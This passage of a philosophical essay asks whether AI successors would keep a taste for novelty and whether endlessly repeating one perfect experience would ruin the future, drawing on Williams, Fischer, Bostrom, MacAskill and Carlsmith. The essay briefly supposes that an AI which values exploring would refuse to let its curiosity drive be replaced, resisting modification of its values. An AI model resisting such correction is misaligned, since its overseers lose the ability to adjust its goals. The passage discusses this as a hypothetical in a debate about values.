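One reader of the same post objected that a finished superintelligence might be able to produce curious behaviour by planning, but something has to drive its learning before it reaches that point. A curiosity drive is a good way to train a learner, because it rewards the learner for improving its understanding even when no other reward is available. The reader therefore expected powerful AIs to have such drives unless designers worked hard to leave them out.

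Another version of the argument is based on language models. They choose each word based on the words before it, so a phrase that appears twice becomes more likely to appear a third time, and the model can get stuck repeating it. To work, an agent needs a way to break these loops. One defender of this argument sees boredom as a way to prevent loops over many timescales, or as a drive to explore more when learning slows down. In November 2025 he put the chance that our AI successors would get bored at about 90 percent, after allowing for kinds of boredom that we wouldn't value.

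This argument bears directly on variety in lives, because the successors he has in mind would live those lives themselves. But an AI could break out of loops only to serve some other goal, as a production manager restarts a jammed machine so that it can go back to making the same part. Loop prevention would produce varied lives only if the AI came to value variety for its own sake.

Yudkowsky's own account of how humans came to enjoy exploring suggests that an AI could also come to value it for its own sake. Like evolution, training rewards useful behaviour without controlling exactly what the learner ends up wanting. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* allows that language models may pick up terminal values in this way, but considers it more likely that a superintelligence would decide when to explore purely by calculation. The paper suggests that even an AI that began with a curiosity drive might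 replace it with something more efficient.

That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the titanium cubes example unless the AI values its curiosity only as a tool. An AI that valued exploring for its own sake would foresee that the replacement would make it explore less, so it would refuse for the same reason that the cube maker refuses happiness. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote, where they expect the pressure towards efficiency to affect AIs that don't otherwise prefer the emotional way of doing things. Designers could also remove the drive themselves by giving an AI strong curiosity early in training and letting it fade as the AI learned to plan its own investigations.

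Nobody has good evidence about how likely a lasting taste for novelty is. In early 2009 Yudkowsky rated the chance of a human kind of boredom as medium for an evolved alien species and low for a paperclip maximizer, whether the maximizer arose from self-improving code or from a programmer's mistake. Both his forecast and the 90 percent estimate are personal judgements, and they conflict less than they seem to because the 90 percent estimate is for AIs trained to act in the world and learn from it.

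They also concern different kinds of boredom. According to *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, another page of the book's supplement, an AI that felt boredom would not be bored by the same things as a human. Training against loops would teach an AI to avoid whatever its designers' test counted as a repeat. If the test compared only exact pixels, the AI could end up like the colour-changing aliens.

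## Would one excellent experience, repeated, make a bad future?

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (29 January 2009) that even if a powerful mind could do without a taste for novelty, its future would be a bad one. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value except boredom and spends the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience". He thinks this omission alone would make the future worthless. He says the same of a future in which people feel that they have made discoveries or found love but haven't, and of one in which unconscious machines make real discoveries. He claims that several omissions would make the future worthless, not that every omission would.

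In the 2011 interview, Yudkowsky described an AI that takes the stars apart for raw materials and builds civilisations full of minds having the most exciting experience possible, over and over. He granted that the moment would be well worth having once. One reader replied that the AI would choose the most valuable moment rather than the most exciting one, because it still has all the other human values.

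This correction weakens the example. A single moment is too short for a friendship or a finished project, so an AI that still cared about these would repeat something longer, perhaps a whole life or the history of a civilisation. Some of the horror of Yudkowsky's picture may come from how short the moment is.

Nobody in this universe needs to feel bored. The AI chose the moment for its excitement, and if memories of earlier repetitions would spoil it, the AI can leave them out. The objection must therefore be about variety, either within one life or across all lives. If the moment lasts a minute, the AI could have one person live through it about 526 trillion times over a billion years, or have 526 trillion people live through it once each. The amount of experience is the same, but in the second case no life contains any repetition, so an argument against repetition within a life may not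 apply.

### One endless life

In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams gives the best-known argument that an endless life would go badly. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman, EM, whom an elixir has kept at age 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and finally refuses to take any more of the elixir.

Williams relies on what he calls categorical desires. Pomona College's *Williams on immortality*, a set of lecture notes, explains that some desires can be satisfied either by getting the thing or by ceasing to want it, while a categorical desire can be satisfied only by getting the thing. In another set of notes from Pomona College, small children want to win a game but are just as content not to play. They really want to avoid the frustration of losing, so their desire to win isn't categorical. Williams's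 argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Categorical desires give people a reason to go on living.
2. I have reason to want an endless life only if the person living it is still me and the life serves the aims I have now.
3. If my character stays the same, I will eventually run out of categorical desires and be left bored, like EM.
4. If my character changes enough to supply new ones, the life no longer serves the aims I have now.

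Williams concludes that nobody has good reason to want to live for ever. *Morality and the Human Condition* (2020), an online philosophy course, summarizes his conclusion as "immortality would be intolerable wherever it is conceivable". He still thinks death is usually bad, because it frustrates categorical desires.

Williams treats boredom as something close to a perception of how little one's surroundings have to offer. This supports Yudkowsky, because a person who deleted the feeling would no longer notice a real defect in their life. But Williams's fourth premise counts against Yudkowsky's hope that minds can keep growing to find new fun. That premise looks too strong, because most 20-year-olds will have different aims at 70 and still have good reason to want to reach 70.

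The American philosopher John Martin Fischer (1994), in *Why Immortality is Not so Bad*, rejects the third premise. He agrees that people lose the desire to repeat some pleasures. Someone who climbs a mountain to overcome a fear of heights, for example, may not want to climb it again. But people return to good meals, music, sex and prayer throughout their lives, and Fischer sees no reason they should ever have to stop if they space these pleasures out. A person with a hundred such pleasures who enjoyed one a day would return to each every hundred days.

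If Fischer is right, an endless life can stay enjoyable without an endless supply of new lessons, so Yudkowsky asks for more novelty than people need. But Fischer doesn't defend repeating one excellent minute forever, because spacing out one pleasure requires others to fill the gaps. His reply also leaves open whether such repetition would be bad for a mind that could restore its appetite instantly and so needed no gaps.

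Ben Bramble, a philosopher who thinks that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, rejects repetition more strongly than Yudkowsky does. According to Livermore's *Valuing Diversity* (2024), Bramble argues that repeated pleasures add nothing to a person's lifetime well-being. If the perfect minute is worth 10 points, a billion years of it are also worth 10. On this view, a hedonist can reject the loop without appealing to anything beyond pleasure.

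The claim has awkward consequences. Bramble must either accept that a second identical day of torture does the victim no further harm or explain why pains work differently from pleasures. A wonderful evening would also do someone no good if they had enjoyed exactly the same evening forty years ago and forgotten it. And if any difference makes a pleasure new, the AI could restore the full 10 points by changing the colour of the wallpaper. More plausibly, repetition reduces the value of a pleasure without removing it.

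In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers people whose technology has solved all their practical problems. They could alter their brains to stop feeling bored, but he treats whether their lives would be interesting as a separate question. A person could be permanently fascinated by something that doesn't merit it. Unless being interesting just means causing interest, a life could therefore be uninteresting even if the person living it never felt bored.

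The philosopher William MacAskill tries to isolate the preference for variety in *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on work with Christian Tarsney and published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run future. He asks readers to imagine an extraordinarily long life in which they can either relive the best possible experience endlessly, guaranteed never to get bored of it, or have a wide range of wonderful experiences. He thinks most people would choose the range. One critic suspects that people choose variety because it has always brought them pleasure, and that they can't set this association aside for a thought experiment.

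### The same life in many minds

If 526 trillion people each live the perfect minute once, the value of their lives depends on whether a second identical experience adds anything to the first. In a 2006 paper on duplicated brains, Bostrom asked whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He used the name "Unification" for the view that they share one. If Unification is true, they all have only one minute of experience between them, and Yudkowsky's universe is nearly worthless however good that minute is.

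Bostrom argues that two brains in identical conscious states have two experiences, not one, as Unification holds. The universe may be so large that every possible human experience already occurs somewhere, and Unification would then imply that torturing someone adds no suffering to the world. MacAskill, in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, a follow-up to the draft, adds that under Unification a copy counts in full if it differs in some trivial detail. The best future would then be a huge number of almost identical lives, which is not what people who value variety want.

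If the experiences are distinct, a classical hedonist can add them up and welcome a universe of orgasmium. MacAskill reports that a number of his readers think a future of identical, perfect lives is the best possible. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter wrote that, from the point of view of the universe, a new happy person is a delight no matter how many similar minds already exist.

They can also support their view with a short proof. Suppose three different people have lives worth 90, 95 and 100. Raising the first two to 100 makes the world better, since two people gain and nobody loses. This improved world has the same welfare levels as a world with three copies of the best-off person, so if only welfare levels matter, the two worlds are equally good. The world of copies is then better than the original, varied one. Anyone who disagrees has to say that something besides welfare levels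 matters.

Livermore says diversity of experience matters. In his example, a society can send out ships carrying frozen embryos, and each ship will found a colony of about a million people. The society can build more ships if every colony starts from the same set of embryos. Livermore stipulates that the identical colonies contain more well-being in total, even after allowing for the risk that one disaster could destroy them all, and that the colonists don't mind having duplicates. He still sees a reason to prefer fewer, different colonies.

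The intuition that repetition is bad seems weaker when a whole society repeats than when a single minute does. One commenter on MacAskill's post thought copying an improved Earth over and over was not obviously worse than a more varied universe.

MacAskill and Tarsney turn the value of variety into a formula. They place possible experiences on a map, with similar ones close together. Each happy experience lights up its own part of the map and the parts nearby, but no part can exceed a fixed maximum brightness. In a toy version the map is a three-by-three grid, and a cell that receives x units of welfare has brightness:

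φ(x) = x / (x + 1)

The value of a world without suffering is the total brightness of its nine cells. Suppose that one kind of experience spreads its welfare equally over six of them:

| World | Total welfare | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one experience | 6 | 3.000 |
| Copies of one experience | 12 | 4.000 |
| Copies of one experience | 6,000 | 5.994 |
| Copies of one experience | 12,000 | 5.997 |
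| Eight kinds in equal amounts | 6,000 | 8.985 |

Doubling the welfare from 6,000 to 12,000 adds only 0.003 to the value of the world of copies, while spreading the original 6,000 over eight kinds of experience adds about 3. In the full theory, though, value rises almost in proportion to the number of copies until there are a great many, so a second copy adds nearly as much as the first. Each experience also covers only a tiny part of the range of possible experiences, so the copies can never achieve more than a tiny fraction of the possible value. MacAskill acknowledges that he chose much of this structure because it gives attractive results. The formula shows that a preference for variety can be made consistent, but it gives a hedonist no new reason to share that preference.

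On this view, if pain saturates as pleasure does, adding more pain to a world that already contains an enormous amount of similar pain does almost no harm. MacAskill calls this "cheap suffering" and considers his view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it.

Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, objected that replacing copies of the best life with varied lives makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill replied that the same objection would rule out any value in nature, art or knowledge beyond what they do for people. He also compared the universe to one long life. Someone who chooses a varied life will have some days that fall short of the best possible experience, and that is no objection to the choice if the life as a whole is richer. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody experiences the variety between strangers' lives the way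 a person experiences the variety in their own.

*The Reified Referent*, a 2026 reply, describes two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, one of them has a foot massage and the other has a wonderful meal. In a second world, both have the meal. All the experiences are equally good. Neither person has any reason to prefer either world, so the author thinks that only an imaginary spectator could. But the author also recognises that the same reasoning threatens the case for equality. If the two people have welfare levels of 2 and 10 and never find out, nobody feels the inequality. A reader who thinks 6 and 6 would be better already accepts that a pattern can matter when nobody experiences it.

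### The case for editing boredom away

Some readers would rather alter their brains to stop feeling bored than have the universe rearranged to suit them. One LessWrong reader planned to ask a friendly superintelligence for this change, and thought it would leave them far happier than people who insisted on jokes they hadn't heard before. *Utopic Nightmares*, a post on the same site, considers removing boredom once technology can do little more to improve life. The post responds to the objection that people like having friends who aren't clones of themselves by arguing that if happiness is what we value, we could produce it directly.

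A reply to that post models a person as an agent that tries to keep as many future options open as possible. Its pleasure at any time is the rate at which its options are growing, plus a constant c. Humans seem to have a negative c, so they suffer when nothing changes. Editing c to be positive would make a stagnant life blissful without adding any options, but a hedonist will answer that options were only a means to pleasure.

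Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong contributor, asks what justifies Yudkowsky in treating two similar habits differently. Most people wouldn't pay a hundred times as much to see a film a hundred times as to see it once, or to save a hundred strangers as to save one. Yudkowsky calls undervaluing the extra lives an error, known as scope insensitivity, and tells people to "shut up and multiply". But he treats losing interest in the repeated film as a gift of evolution that we should protect.

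Dai's partial answer is that we value watching a film only for the feelings it gives us, while some people value strangers' lives apart from any feelings. A commenter added that the hundred strangers are different people, whereas the film is the same each time, so the fair comparison would be with a hundred copies of one stranger. The inhabitants of the repeated-moment universe are such copies, so Yudkowsky's advice to multiply value by the number of people conflicts with his advice not to multiply it for repeats.

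Another commenter suggested that both views could hold if the value of a population were the square root of its size. Each additional person would then add less value than the one before, but with eight billion people alive, saving a hundred would still be worth almost exactly a hundred times as much as saving one. Multiplying could therefore be right for every charitable donation today but wrong for trillions of copies.

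Dai also notes that people regret some of their boredoms. A music lover may be sorry that a favourite piece no longer moves them, and a wife may wish she were as much in love as before. Dai guesses that after careful reflection we would reduce some boredoms but not eliminate them. Editing away only some of them risks leaving a person doing the one thing that no longer bores them, over and over.

### How much would be lost

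Yudkowsky goes beyond preferring variety and says that a future without it would lose nearly everything. In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this claim and sets out the best general argument he knows for it. The argument is that two sets of values can agree about ordinary choices and still disagree about extreme ones. A superintelligence that searches all possible futures for the best one by its own standards will probably find something extreme, where the two sets of values no longer agree. Carlsmith doesn't find this conclusive, because it doesn't explain when and why they should stop agreeing. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples involve very particular changes to human values, so little follows from them about small errors in general.

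Carlsmith's main concern is that the argument applies to humans too. Several of his friends are content with repeating an optimal experience forever. If they would still be content after full reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards they are in effect paperclip maximizers. Reflection might lead everyone to agree, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Until someone does, the claim that a repetitive future lacks most of what humans value is true of only some humans.

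Forethought's 2025 essay *No Easy Eutopia* offers a model of how one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future. The model multiplies factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.01 on diversity would have a total score of about 0.007, losing more than 99 percent of its potential value. If the factors were averaged instead, it would score 0.72. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on variety being a multiplier, which *No Easy Eutopia* suggests as one possible model but does not prove. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply, objects that the model cannot represent futures worse than extinction, though a universe of bliss is presumably better than extinction.

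The essay also describes views on which repetition is the goal. If value simply adds up across space, some arrangement of matter produces the most value for the resources it uses, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. A varied future could then waste almost all the value it could have produced. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, therefore lists a future of identical lives as a possible catastrophe only if diversity matters morally.

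If MacAskill's 2026 theory is right, a good future is an even narrower target than Yudkowsky suggested. A future full of joyful and highly varied lives could still miss most of the possible value if all those lives were recognisably human, because it would leave out the other possible kinds of life.

These fractions are on the scale used in Forethought's essay, where extinction counts as 0 and the best future we could realistically hope for counts as 1. A future is worth 0.01 if it is as good as a gamble with a 1 percent chance of that best future and a 99 percent chance of extinction. Anyone who thinks the repeated-moment universe is worth less than 0.01 must prefer this gamble to a guarantee of trillions of blissful lives. Some people may accept that. But in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse, who wrote the essay with MacAskill, warns against treating a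 future with a tiny score as barren or hollow, since our own world with all its pain removed might also score very low.
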